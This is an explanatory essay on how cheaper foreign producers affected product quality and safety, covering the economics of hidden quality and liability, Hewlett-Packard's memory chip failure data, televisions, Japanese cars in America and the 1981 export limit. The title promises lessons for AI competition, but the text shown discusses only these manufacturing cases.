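# How cheaper foreign competitors changed product safety, and what this implies for AI

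## What it means for competition to raise or lower safety

Import competition is the pressure that a country's producers face from foreign firms' goods, whether those goods are imported or made locally. Since the 1960s, cheaper foreign producers have entered the markets for televisions, cars, medicines, aircraft parts and battery-powered devices. Buyers have usually gained from lower prices, but the effects on safety have varied. In some of these markets, products became more reliable or protected their users better, while in others people died from defects that no buyer could have seen. Low-priced Chinese AI models now compete with American ones, which raises the same question about safety.

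A cheaper foreign producer (the entrant) could plausibly affect the firms already in the market (the incumbents) in two ways. Price pressure could make them cut costs. An incumbent that is losing sales would look for savings its customers will not notice, such as using a cheaper material inside a sealed part or skipping an inspection. If the entrant's products are better, it could instead force the incumbents to improve. David Garvin, a scholar of manufacturing quality, opened *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1984) with an example of this: the superior reliability of many Japanese products had caused "considerable soul-searching among American managers", who in one survey ranked high quality standards as their chief concern.

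Both accounts can be true of the same firm, which may fix the faults its customers complain about while lowering the quality of what they cannot see. Which effect is stronger may also depend on how far a producer is from the quality frontier, the best quality any producer in the world now achieves.

### Safety, reliability and quality

Safety is how rarely a product injures or kills its user or other people. Reliability is how rarely it fails in use. A failure need not hurt anyone. For example, a television that will not switch on is unreliable but harmless. Making a product safer can even make it less reliable, because a machine designed to shut down at the slightest sign of trouble will stop working more often.

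Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a blunter illustration of the difference between reliability and safety in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. The same gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but it is no longer safe. Her industrial example is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while polluting the land around it.

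The Institute for Manufacturing's *Quality Framework* lists Garvin's eight dimensions of quality: performance, features, reliability, conformance to specification, durability, ease of repair, looks, and reputation with buyers. Safety is not one of them, so a finding that foreign competition raised "quality" may reflect better finish and fewer breakdowns without showing whether anyone was less likely to be hurt.

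The law has to specify how much safety is enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers most consumer goods that have no safety law of their own. It defines a safe product as one that presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and those risks must be acceptable and consistent with strong consumer protection. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a product that often bruises people and one that very rarely kills them may both count as dangerous.

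### Three outcomes that look alike

Saying that competition "raised safety" can mean three things. The entrant's product may be safer than the incumbents' products, the incumbents may make their own products safer in response, or the government may tighten the legal standard. The legal standard is the level of safety the law requires, which may differ from the standard in practice, the level producers deliver.

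An industry's average safety combines the safety of the entrant's products with any change in the incumbents' products, so the average alone can't show how competition affected the incumbents. Suppose the incumbents' cars are involved in 20 deaths per billion kilometres and the entrant's in 10. If the entrant takes 30% of the driving, the average falls from 20 to 17, even though the incumbents' cars are no safer. Now suppose instead that the entrant's cars are involved in 30 deaths per billion kilometres, and that the incumbents respond by improving from 20 to 15. With the same market share, the average falls only to 19.5, even though competition has made most cars on the road a quarter safer.

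A safer rival does not automatically change the law either. Under the European Union regulation, the fact that a safer design is feasible or that less risky products are on the market is not a ground for calling a product dangerous, so an incumbent may keep selling the less safe one. But if a product lacks the presumption of safety given to those that meet a recognised standard, the authorities must also consider the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect, and a safer entrant can change both. A tighter legal standard is also ambiguous evidence, because legislators often act after a scandal, and the standard in practice may have fallen first.

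### Hidden quality

Much of safety is hidden quality, which a buyer cannot judge before purchase and often cannot judge afterward. Most drivers, for example, never learn whether their airbags would work in a crash.

The standard analysis of such markets is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars ("lemons" are bad ones). Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would leave both better off. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 also withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the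 buyer refuses again. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof's argument about used cars also applies to manufacturers, even though they choose the quality of what they sell and his car owners do not. He noted that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who provided it. Foreign entrants are often in this position, because buyers who know nothing about a particular factory judge it by its country. As one remedy, Akerlof pointed to quality control in India, which in some form covered about 85% of exports by 1967. He also listed private remedies, including guarantees, professional licences and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere.

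How strong is that retaliation? Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked it out. Let *p* be the price of a good product, *c* the cost of making it, and *c*₀ the cost of making the worst version that the law allows. Buyers discover the true quality one period after the sale, and *r* is the interest rate over that period. A firm that cheats pockets *p* − *c*₀ once and then leaves the market. A firm that stays honest earns *p* − *c* in every period, a stream worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times that margin today. Honesty pays only if

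*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

The good product must sell for enough above its cost that the firm would lose more if caught cheating than it saves by cheating. If cheating saves $3 a unit and the interest rate is 5% a period, a margin of 15 cents is enough. But Shapiro also allowed for attributes that buyers may fail to notice even after using the product, and gave safety features as his example. For these, the required margin is divided by the chance that buyers notice in each period. If that chance is one in a hundred, the 15 cents becomes $15. Long gaps between purchases and slow discovery also raise the required margin.

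Shapiro did not model imports, but his condition shows how they can lower hidden quality. Suppose an incumbent earns $20 on each carefully made unit until a cheaper foreign rival drives the margin down to $10. That is still more than enough to deter the firm from allowing faults that customers notice at once, but not enough to deter it from cutting hidden quality, which requires a margin of $15. The same price pressure can therefore leave visible quality intact, or even improve it, while hidden quality declines.

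In Shapiro's model, a new firm has no reputation, so it must at first sell good products at the price of the worst ones and treat the loss as an investment. A low price may therefore come from a careful entrant trying to earn buyers' trust or from a careless one, and buyers cannot tell which.

Raising the legal minimum helps in this model because it shrinks the saving from cheating, but it hurts buyers who would have preferred a cheaper, worse product. Guarantees help less than one might hope because they can expire long before the product is expected to wear out. Shapiro's example is a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year but that its owner expects to last ten. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality with a delay. William Rogerson (1983) was somewhat more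 hopeful in *Reputation and Product Quality*. He found that even where customers judge quality poorly after use, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. That mechanism depends on some customers noticing a difference in quality, and when a defect shows itself in only one of 10,000 units, the other 9,999 owners have nothing to report.

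### The three-dollar part

Suppose a maker can save $3 a unit by fitting a cheaper part that fails in one unit out of 10,000, and each failure does $1 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 a unit. Over a million units, the maker saves $3 million and causes about 100 failures, which do $100 million of harm.

The maker's decision depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for through lawsuits, fines or lost business. If it expects to pay 5%, the cheap part saves $3 a unit but costs it $5 in harm, so it keeps the safe part. It switches if it expects to pay less than 3%. At 2%, for example, the cheap part still saves $3 but costs it only $2 in harm.

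Such low percentages are plausible. Victims may never connect the injury with the product, a foreign maker may be out of reach of the courts, and a bankrupt maker cannot pay. In 2025, Ellen Bublick reviewed a survey of more than 17,000 American adults for the law journal Jotwell. She reported that about a quarter of those with a significant injury or illness blamed someone else for it, and that only about 2% sued. This shows that few injuries or illnesses lead to a lawsuit, but it does not measure how often makers of defective goods escape liability, because many of the illnesses were nobody's fault.

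The decision also depends on when the $5 falls due. If that is in ten years, a firm that borrows at 10% a year values it today at $1.93, less than the $3 it saves now. A price war that leaves an incumbent short of cash can change its decision even if the law and the part stay the same.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should award damages beyond the actual harm when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. A maker held liable for only one failure in fifty would have to pay fifty times the harm, or $50 million, each time it was held liable for its expected liability to equal the full $100 a unit.

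Published test results can deter a maker from using the cheap part even if nobody ever sues. Suppose a testing body publishes which models contain it. A fully informed buyer who stood to suffer the harm would want $100 off the price. Even if buyers ignore most of the danger and want only $4 off, the maker loses more than the $3 it saves. Lost sales can have the same effect. If the maker earns $200 a unit, losing 2% of its customers costs it more than the cheap part saves.

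Scholars of product liability disagree about how far this mechanism reaches. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that the case for liability is weak for a wide range of products, because firms already face safety regulation and lose sales if they harm their customers. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). Even the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), which is sceptical of broad liability, accepts that markets produce the right level of safety on their own only if consumers are fully informed of the risks.

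Giving buyers information also fails when the victim is someone else. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) argues that a consumer can pass her expected harm back to the firm by paying less for the product. A bystander has no part in the sale, and if the $1 million harm falls on a passer-by, a buyer who has read the test report has no selfish reason to ask for a discount. Third-party harm therefore calls for a gatekeeper, meaning a regulator, tester, large buyer or insurer that can keep a product out of the market or publicly give it a low rating.

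The tester must also be able to find the fault. A laboratory that simply runs 100 units has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one unit in 10,000, and would need to run about 30,000 units for a 95% chance. Useful tests examine the part itself or recreate the conditions that make it fail.

### How to tell whether safety has changed

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recommend comparing accident rates for one particular activity over a common operating time. Researchers had cited aircraft carriers as models of high reliability, yet carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. For most products, nobody has such a rate for each maker, so investigators use other measures.

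Failure rates, such as the average time before a first breakdown, come from repair records and owner surveys. They are available only after the product has been in use for some time, and they count a battery that dies the same as one that catches fire. Factory defect rates are available sooner, but they only measure departures from the design, so a product with a dangerous design can have a defect rate of zero.

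Crash tests allow a fair comparison between makers before many people have been hurt. But they cover only a few set collisions, which manufacturers know in advance, so a car can do well at the tested angle and badly at another. Testers generally crash new cars, which tells them little about a part that decays over ten years. Because testers also revise their requirements, a top rating from one year may not equal a top rating from another. Leveson's column makes the related point that testing can show whether software meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements were right.

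For medicines, regulators collect adverse event reports, in which doctors, patients and companies describe harm that they suspect a drug caused. Those suspicions may be wrong, and the number of reports does not show how many people took the drug without trouble. Harm also goes unreported when nobody connects it to the drug. If a weak pill fails to control a disease, for example, the patient and the doctor may both blame the disease. Newspaper coverage can sharply increase reports about a product that is no worse than before.

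Recalls are the easiest of these measures to count and perhaps the easiest to misread. The number rises when products get worse, but also when inspectors check more carefully or firms report problems sooner. A recall over a misprinted label counts the same as a recall over fires. In European Union law, a recall concerns goods that have already reached consumers, while stopping goods earlier in the supply chain counts as a withdrawal. A regulator that catches a bad shipment in the warehouse will therefore record fewer recalls, as will one that doesn't inspect shipments at all.

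## Japanese memory chips and televisions in the American market

In the late 1970s, American computer makers began buying memory chips from Japanese firms. One of them, Hewlett-Packard (HP), a Californian maker of computers and instruments, kept careful records of how often the chips failed. In 1977, HP started producing a computer with 16K random access memory (RAM) chips, each of which holds about 16,000 binary digits of the data the computer is working on. American firms had invented these chips but could not supply enough acceptable ones, so HP somewhat reluctantly turned to Japanese suppliers as well. Chuck House, who had managed engineers at HP, tells the story in *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir* (2012).

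HP was then struggling with faulty chips. Richard Anderson, who ran its Data Systems Division, writes in his memoir, *Together Forever*, that his staff opened some failed chips from one supplier and found loose bits of contact wire inside. These could cause a short circuit when somebody moved the computer. HP could not open every chip, so it put each finished computer on a shake table to provoke the failure before a customer did.

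### The Hewlett-Packard figures

On 25 March 1980, Anderson presented HP's test results at a Washington seminar hosted by a trade association, the Electronic Industries Association of Japan. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reprinted his figures in *Manufacturing* (1983), a chapter of its report on competition in electronics.

| Supplier of 16K chips | Failed HP's incoming inspection | Failed in use, per thousand hours | HP's overall score |
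|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese 1 | 0% | 0.010% | 89.9 |
| Japanese 2 | 0% | 0.019% | 87.2 |
| Japanese 3 | 0% | 0.012% | 87.2 |
| American 1 | 0.19% | 0.090% | 86.1 |
| American 2 | 0.11% | 0.059% | 63.3 |
| American 3 | 0.19% | 0.267% | 48.1 |

Incoming inspection means HP's tests of chips on arrival. The overall score weighted ten factors equally, including cost and delivery, and one American supplier came close to the Japanese firms' scores. The Japanese firms were evidently Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and the American ones Intel, Mostek and Texas Instruments, though the table may not list them in that order.

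These small percentages mattered because a computer with one megabyte of memory needed 512 such chips. Running continuously, it would go about a month on average before a chip failed if the chips came from the worst American supplier, and more than two years if they came from the best Japanese supplier.

Later accounts often reduced the table to a single ratio. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Chips* reported that Japanese products had one twenty-seventh the defect rate of American ones. That figure compares the worst American supplier (0.267%) with the best Japanese one (0.010%). The simple averages are 0.139% for the American suppliers and 0.014% for the Japanese, a tenfold difference, and the best American supplier had about three times the failure rate of the worst Japanese one. House's blog post *connecting is such fun* (2009) says the Japanese chips were "1000% more likely to pass incoming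 inspection", which is impossible because more than 99.8% of the American chips passed.

### Objections and other data

Intel and Texas Instruments dismissed the talk as "sour grapes", according to House's post. They had some reason to be suspicious, because HP competed with Intel in microprocessors, was in a bitter dispute with Texas Instruments over calculator patents, and stood to gain from pressing its suppliers to do better. But the OTA reported that the semiconductor industry generally accepted the results as valid and argued instead about the reasons for them.

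One explanation was "quality dumping". Some American spokesmen claimed that Japanese firms sorted their chips and sent the best to important customers such as HP, planning to ship ordinary ones once they had driven out their competitors. The OTA thought this implausible as a general strategy, because the firms would have had to send the worse chips to other customers, including those in Japan, and would have risked losing those customers.

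The OTA's contractor also surveyed chip makers and buyers, and found a smaller gap than HP had. For 16K chips, failures in use averaged 0.125% per thousand hours for six American suppliers, between four and five times the average of 0.027% for three Japanese ones. The best American firm, at 0.017%, had a lower failure rate than two of the three Japanese firms. At incoming inspection, buyers rejected an average of 0.87% of Japanese chips and 1.7% of American ones, but the American average is also 0.87% without one supplier, whose rate was 4.11%.

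Inspection results for the older 4K chips favored the American suppliers instead. Buyers rejected 1.07% of the chips from the one Japanese supplier in the survey and an average of 0.53% from three American suppliers. Yet none of the Japanese supplier's 4K chips failed in use, while the American failure rates ran from 0.052% to 0.102% per thousand hours, so a buyer who looked only at inspection results would have picked the less reliable chips.

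Batches from the same firm also varied widely. One American supplier of 4K chips had a good average rejection rate of 0.41%, but its rates for individual batches ranged from zero to 24.5%. With so much variation, a comparison based on a few shipments could easily have favoured the wrong country.

### How quickly American chips improved

HP's later figures covered failures after burn-in, a stress test that heats and runs chips to make the weak ones fail early. Burn-in mostly reveals manufacturing faults and gives little indication of how long a sound chip will last. Between the first and second halves of 1980, the average failure rate for three American suppliers fell from 0.97% to 0.35%. The average for four Japanese suppliers barely changed, from 0.25% to 0.24%. One American firm's rate fell from 1.20% to 0.20%, lower than that of two of the Japanese firms, which were both still at 0.40%.

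Six months is a short time to redesign a chip or rebuild a factory. The OTA noted that American firms sorted chips and sent better lots to buyers who insisted on them, so HP may have received better chips before the industry as a whole was making them. But the improvement continued, and by 1983 there were reports that 16K chips from several American firms were, on average, about as good as Japanese ones. The OTA partly credited the competitive pressure that followed the publicity of 1980.

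The Japanese firms were meanwhile improving newer products. Natural radiation can erase data in a memory chip without damaging the chip itself. Japanese makers seem to have adopted protection against these "soft errors" sooner than American ones, and the OTA suggested that the Japanese makers may have been more willing to accept the extra cost.

### How the Japanese firms did it

After the Second World War, Japanese managers knew that foreigners regarded their exports as cheap and shoddy. As in Akerlof's market for used cars, one careless exporter could damage the reputation of the others. A 1949 law made the government responsible for product standards and required exports to carry official approval. The Export Inspection Law of 1957 added standards and provided for testing laboratories. It was aimed mostly at smaller companies rather than the large firms that later sold chips to HP. The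 OTA did not estimate how much these laws contributed.

A private movement for quality grew alongside the laws. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers spread foreign methods through courses and publications, and the American specialists W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran lectured widely in Japan in the 1950s. A radio course on quality control sold about 100,000 textbooks in 1956, its first year. From 1962, workers formed "quality circles", small groups that looked for ways to improve their own work.

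Japanese firms gave line managers and workers much of the responsibility for quality that American firms left to a separate department. Workers could reject faulty parts that arrived at their stations. At Matsushita, an electronics company, new assembly workers trained for a month before joining the line, including a week on quality control. Their American counterparts typically got a few minutes of instruction from a foreman. Japanese firms also rotated young design engineers through production and investigated failures that others might have ignored. One American buyer was surprised when a Japanese supplier sent a team of engineers to study a batch with a defect rate of 0.25%.

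Better machinery explains less of the quality gap. The OTA found that Japanese production equipment did not appear superior and that Japanese firms still bought much of it from American suppliers. House argues that a tester from HP's Japanese joint venture did make a large difference, because it let chip makers control impurities more precisely. He writes that American chip makers ignored the tester, so the venture sold it to Japanese ones. His evidence is mainly sales records and interviews, which can show who bought the tester but not how much of the quality gap it caused.

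David Garvin tried to separate such causes in a 1983 study of room air conditioners, which factories in both countries made. According to Flower (1990), Garvin first identified the plants that made the best products. He then visited plants, sent out hundreds of questionnaires and compared each step of manufacture to find the differences that mattered. *Japan Can Learn Quality from the U.S.* (Sloma-Williams, 2006) summarises a later paper on the two countries, in which Garvin listed poor design, defective materials, bad workmanship and outdated equipment as causes of quality problems. Stricter inspection of finished goods would not remove these causes.

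In chip making, higher quality could also lower costs. A factory makes many chips at once on a thin slice of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) puts the average Japanese yield in 1986 at about 75%, 15 percentage points above the American average for similar chips. Suppose a wafer of 100 chips costs $150 to process. Each working chip then costs $2 at a 75% yield and $2.50 at 60%. Higher yields therefore gave Japanese firms room to cut prices without cutting quality.

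### Televisions

Colour televisions followed a similar course, though the evidence for this is weaker. Japanese makers had a strong reason to sell reliable sets in the United States because they bypassed the dealer networks that American brands used, and so had no large service organisation to repair sets that broke down.

Japanese manufacturers designed their sets to draw less power and ran the picture tubes at lower voltages, which reduced picture quality somewhat but kept the components cooler. They also used fewer parts. One Panasonic model went from 1,023 parts in 1972 to 488 in 1976. Zenith, an American maker, cut its 25-inch set from 685 parts to 441 in under two years, but didn't start until 1977. An engineering executive at Warwick, another American maker, admitted that "much of the design work happened after the product was introduced", when customers reported failures.

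The magazine Consumer Reports ran the largest survey, asking nearly 200,000 owners about 19-inch sets sold between 1975 and 1979. It rated reliability by the average cost of repairs in 1979. All nine Japanese brands were better than average. Of the six brands that the OTA counted as American, one was average and five were worse. But when the OTA's contractor asked 60 repair shops to rank seven brands for reliability, the shops put Zenith first, Sony second and RCA third. The magazine had rated both Zenith and RCA worse than average.

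The repair shops considered sets of every size, which may explain part of the disagreement. But there were only 60 shops, in three areas, while the magazine heard from more than 40,000 owners of Zenith sets alone. The OTA concluded that Japanese sets probably were more reliable during the 1970s, but that the difference may have been smaller than their reputation suggested. It noted that emphasizing both the image and the reality of quality had also helped Japanese carmakers enter the American market.

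American television makers responded by testing components and finished sets more thoroughly, automating production and importing parts. One of them found that Japanese picture tubes failed during assembly a third as often as American ones. Some of the improvement in American factories came under Japanese owners. Quality rose quickly at Quasar after Matsushita bought it from Motorola in 1974, but it started low because Motorola had invested little in the business for years before the sale.

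### Who could see the difference

Most people who used computers could not judge the quality of the memory chips inside them, but the firms that built the computers could. HP, the largest buyer of American memory chips for a decade, tested the chips it bought. Computer makers also bore much of the cost of failures. According to the OTA, a faulty chip in 1980 typically cost $5 to find and repair on a circuit board, $50 in a complete system and $500 once a customer had it. At HP's failure rates, a chip from the worst American supplier would cause almost $12 of such repairs in a year of continuous running, compared with 44 cents for a chip from the best Japanese supplier.

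Other buyers had less reason to test chips. A toy maker might not test them at all and rely on customers' complaints, because other parts of the toy were more likely to fail first. Television owners had no way to test their sets, and they could learn little about a brand from a single breakdown, so they could judge brands only when a magazine pooled the experience of many owners.

All these figures measure reliability. HP counted failed chips and the television surveys counted repairs, but neither recorded injuries. Whether a chip failure can hurt someone depends partly on the product around the chip. Car engineers, for example, designed electronic engine controls so that a failed memory chip would not suddenly stop the engine.

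### Exit and recovery

Improving their chips did not keep most American producers in the memory business. According to House, Japanese firms had less than 10% of that business in 1977 and more than 80% of the market for 64K chips within six years. Demand slumped in 1985, and Japanese firms, which had invested heavily in new factories, often sold below cost. The Los Angeles Times reported that seven of the nine American makers of dynamic RAM, the main type of memory chip, had left the business by 1986.

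Intel was among them. According to Lécuyer, its executives learned in 1978 that Japanese chips had fewer defects, but they were slow to see that Japanese factories were also cheaper to run. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office kept warning them. Eugene Flath, then head of component production, recalled that "nobody believed him, including me". Intel's engineers began visiting Japanese plants in late 1983 and found yields of around 90%.

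Between 1980 and 1984, Intel cut its defect rate by almost nine-tenths, doubled its yields to about 50% and persuaded some customers to stop inspecting its chips on arrival, but its costs were still too high. In late 1984, Japanese firms began cutting the price of EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off, which were Intel's main source of profit. Within a year, the price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3, well below what it cost to make. Intel lost $200 million in 1986.

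Intel stopped making dynamic RAM, closed eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 workers. But its new head of manufacturing, Craig Barrett, spent heavily on the remaining factories. Engineers had been removing a source of contamination only after proving that it lowered yields, but they now followed the Japanese practice of cleaning everything. Barrett trained engineers and technicians in statistical control, automated much of the work and paid equipment suppliers bonuses for keeping their machines running.

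Intel developed its own method, called "copy exactly". Engineers perfected a process in one development plant and then reproduced it in the factories, down to the length of the pipe connections. New factories could match the development plant's yields almost immediately, which had previously taken two years. Intel's overall yields rose from roughly 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992, when it was the world's largest chip maker.

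Foreign competition forced this reform, but government protection helped Intel survive long enough to complete it. A 1986 trade agreement set minimum prices for Japanese chips, and a stronger yen made imports more expensive. Intel officials told the Los Angeles Times that the company would not have had the revenue to develop the microprocessors on which it rebuilt its business if the U.S. government had not stopped the dumping of EPROM memory chips.

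## Japanese cars in the American market

Japanese carmakers' first attempt to sell in the United States failed because their cars performed poorly and were badly made. Toyota and Nissan then followed the example of Volkswagen, whose small Beetle had sold well since the 1950s. The National Academies' *The Sources of Competitive Advantage* says they built dealer networks and offered small cars that were noticeably better than their price suggested. Industry members of the study's panel believed that, by about 1980, a Japanese firm could make a small car and ship it to America for $1,200 to $1,500 less than it cost an American firm to make a similar one. The Japanese firms used part of that saving to improve the car instead of cutting its price further.

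American carmakers had fought off imports once before. *The Voluntary Export Restraint (VER) Agreement with Japan on Automobiles* (Tong and Bures, 2003) shows that imports fell from 7.6% of new cars in 1960 to 4.9% in 1962, after American carmakers brought out their own compact models. But small cars earned them little profit, so they soon made their compacts bigger, and imports recovered. The Japanese share of the market was 3.7% in 1970, 12.0% in 1978 and 21.8% in 1981. The last increase followed the Iranian revolution of 1979, which raised fuel prices and increased demand for small cars that American carmakers could not supply. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) recorded a 21% fall in sales of American cars in 1980 and the loss of 189,000 of the industry's 929,000 jobs.

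### The reliability gap

According to industry figures for 1979, the Dodge Omni had 4.10 defects per car after one month of use, the Ford Pinto 3.70 and the Chevrolet Chevette 3.00, while Hondas averaged 1.23 and Toyotas 0.71. The Japanese lead was greatest in things an owner could see or hear, such as paint, rattles and badly aligned doors. Some American and imported cars were close in mechanical reliability, and the National Academies thought American cars resisted rust better.

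Later figures come from several sources that used different methods. Consumer Reports asked its readers about problems with their cars, and The Auto Channel's *20 Years of Consumer Reports Surveys Show Gains in New Auto Reliability* (2001) reports the results. J.D. Power, a market research firm, asked buyers about 89 possible problems within 90 days of purchase, and the Los Angeles Times' *Complaints About Japanese Autos Rise, Survey Says* reports its figures. John Schnapp, a consultant, estimated the warranty costs in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-made cars work to close quality gap*. David Cole of the University of Michigan gave the figures for defects per car in the same newspaper's *Carmakers Narrow Quality Gap*.

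| Measure | Year | American cars | Japanese cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new cars (Consumer Reports) | 1980 | 105 | 34 |
| First-year warranty cost per car (Schnapp) | early 1980s | $300–400 | $35–50 |
| Defects per car (Cole) | early 1980s | 6–8 | 2 |
| Problems per 100 new cars (J.D. Power) | 1987 | 177 | 129 |
| Problems per 100 new cars (J.D. Power) | 1988 | 176 | 144 |
| Defects per car (Cole) | 1992 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
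| Problems per 100 new cars (Consumer Reports) | 2000 | 23 | 11 |

The gap between American and Japanese cars in Consumer Reports' figures shrank from 71 problems per 100 cars to 12. All three big American firms helped narrow it. According to the Associated Press' *Reliability improves on U.S. cars but Japanese brands still tops*, the problem rate for each firm's whole range fell from 108 to 24 at General Motors (GM), from 107 to 21 at Ford and from 91 to 23 at Chrysler.

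Yet American cars still had twice as many problems as Japanese ones in 2000. They had also gone from about ten years behind in 1990 to about fifteen, because Japanese firms kept improving too. In 1990, new American cars averaged 36 problems per 100 cars, which The Christian Science Monitor's *US Cars Become More Reliable* (1991) described as about the Japanese level of a decade earlier. In 2000, they had only reached the Japanese level of 1985.

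Cole's figures suggest that the gap between American and Japanese cars had almost closed by 1992, so the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Surveys record complaints, which can rise without any change in the car. Between 1987 and 1988, the gap in J.D. Power's survey narrowed by 16 problems per 100 cars, but 15 of the 16 were due to an increase in complaints about Japanese cars. Staff at the firm suspected that steep price rises had made buyers of Japanese cars more demanding. American brands first overtook imports in the survey in 2010, according to J.D. Power's *Domestic Brands Surpass Imports in Initial Quality for the First Time* (2010).

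### How Detroit improved

The reliability gap between American and Japanese cars grew before it shrank. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, compared each American firm's repair ratings in Consumer Reports with the Japanese average on a five-point scale. GM trailed by 1.42 points in the 1977 model year and by 2.89 in 1980. Ford's gap grew from 1.33 to 2.30, while Chrysler's shrank slightly from 2.77 to 2.40. Japanese firms were gaining customers rapidly in those years, so competition did not immediately make American cars more reliable. One likely reason is that American firms were redesigning much of their range to save fuel and meet new pollution limits, which introduced new faults.

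Lost sales gave Detroit a strong motive to make its cars more reliable. In a 1979 survey, 91.6% of people who owned imported subcompacts, the smallest class of car, said they would buy the same model again, compared with 77.2% of those who owned American ones. Poor reliability also cost the manufacturers money directly. By Schnapp's figures, an American firm spent roughly $300 more per car on first-year repairs than a Japanese firm did. He thought American warranty costs had probably halved by 1987. By then, American firms were competing to offer longer warranties, and Chrysler had extended its own to seven years or 70,000 miles. A longer warranty gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent faults that appear later, because it has to pay to repair them.

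As with televisions, published surveys let buyers compare brands and avoid those with poor quality. In 1988, Consumer Reports wrote that even Ford's popular Taurus was having more repair problems than average. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of such publicity from the effect of lost sales, because each increased the other.

Managers also needed to know how to make better cars. In 1984, Toyota and GM began building cars together in Fremont, California, in a factory that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran the factory with its own methods, but most of the first workers had worked there under GM and kept the same union. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared assembly defects at three factories in the mid-1980s. GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, had 130 defects per 100 cars, while Fremont and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan each had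 45. In J.D. Power's 1988 survey, Fremont's Chevrolet Nova was the only American-built car among the ten with the fewest complaints.

At Fremont, Toyota got good results from people who had worked for GM, so worker selection explains much less there than at the other Japanese factories in America. *Competition in the 1990s* (Cole, Flynn and McAlinden, 1994) points out that those factories generally opened far from the old car-making centres and chose their workers carefully from many applicants, so Detroit was in effect competing against "an all-star team".

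GM was slow to apply the lesson elsewhere. In the 1985 model year it still trailed Japanese carmakers by 2.59 points on Crandall's scale, a wider gap than Ford's or Chrysler's. But by 1992, a GM factory in Oklahoma had J.D. Power's highest rating in North America.

By 1993, 53% of the cars that Japanese firms sold in the United States and Canada were built there, and Cole and colleagues write that the firms' factories had become benchmarks for the American industry. Many people in Detroit had expected the firms to lose their advantage once they had to manufacture in America. American firms learned to have parts delivered just as the assembly line needed them, to involve workers and suppliers in solving problems, and to keep making small improvements. Some American plants had used each of these methods before, but the industry had never adopted them widely.

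In *Would You Buy a Honda Made in the U.S.?*, Lacetera and Sydnor (2012) tested whether Japanese carmakers' American factories matched the quality of their factories in Japan. They studied over 565,000 used cars of Japanese makes offered at American wholesale auctions between 2002 and 2008. Models such as the Honda Accord and the Toyota Camry came from factories in both countries, and each car's identification number shows where it was assembled. They compared cars of the same model, year, body and engine, and adjusted for mileage. Cars assembled in Japan sold for only $62 more on average, less than 1% of the average price of $8,545. The two groups also had similar reconditioning costs, declared defects and disputes after the sale.

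Most of that $62 came from older Toyotas. Camrys from the 1993 to 2001 model years sold for about 3% more if they were built in Japan. After Toyota redesigned the car for 2002, the American-built ones sold for 1% to 2% more. Hondas showed no difference on average, perhaps because Honda had started American production about five years before Toyota.

Auction prices reflect only what dealers can see or have learned about a car, so they could fail to reflect a hidden defect. The study also did not compare Japanese makes with American ones. Still, its findings make it hard to blame Detroit's poor quality on American workers or suppliers, since Honda and Toyota relied increasingly on both.

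### The 1981 limit on Japanese exports

In 1980, Ford and the United Auto Workers, the industry's main union, asked the government for protection from imports. The trade commission turned them down by three votes to two (Nelson 1996, *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*). The majority found that the recession had hurt Detroit more than imports had, and that the shift in demand towards small cars had hurt it at least as much as imports. Congress began preparing a quota anyway. President Reagan, who favoured free trade, instead persuaded Japan to limit its own exports.

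Japan agreed to ship no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States from April 1981. The limit had little effect at first because few people were buying cars, but it began to restrict imports when demand recovered in 1983. It rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and lasted until 1994.

A limit on the number of cars encourages exporters to send better, more expensive ones. Suppose a basic car costs $4,000 to supply and gives its buyer 100 units of service, while a better one costs $4,900 and gives 120. The basic car is the better value, at $40 a unit against $40.83. Now suppose a quota makes the right to export one car worth $1,000. Adding that to the cost of each car brings the totals to $5,000 and $5,900, or $50 a unit for the basic car and $49.17 for the better one, so the exporter switches to the better car. A 25% tariff would instead raise both costs by the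 same proportion, to $50 and $51.04 a unit, and the basic car would remain the better value.

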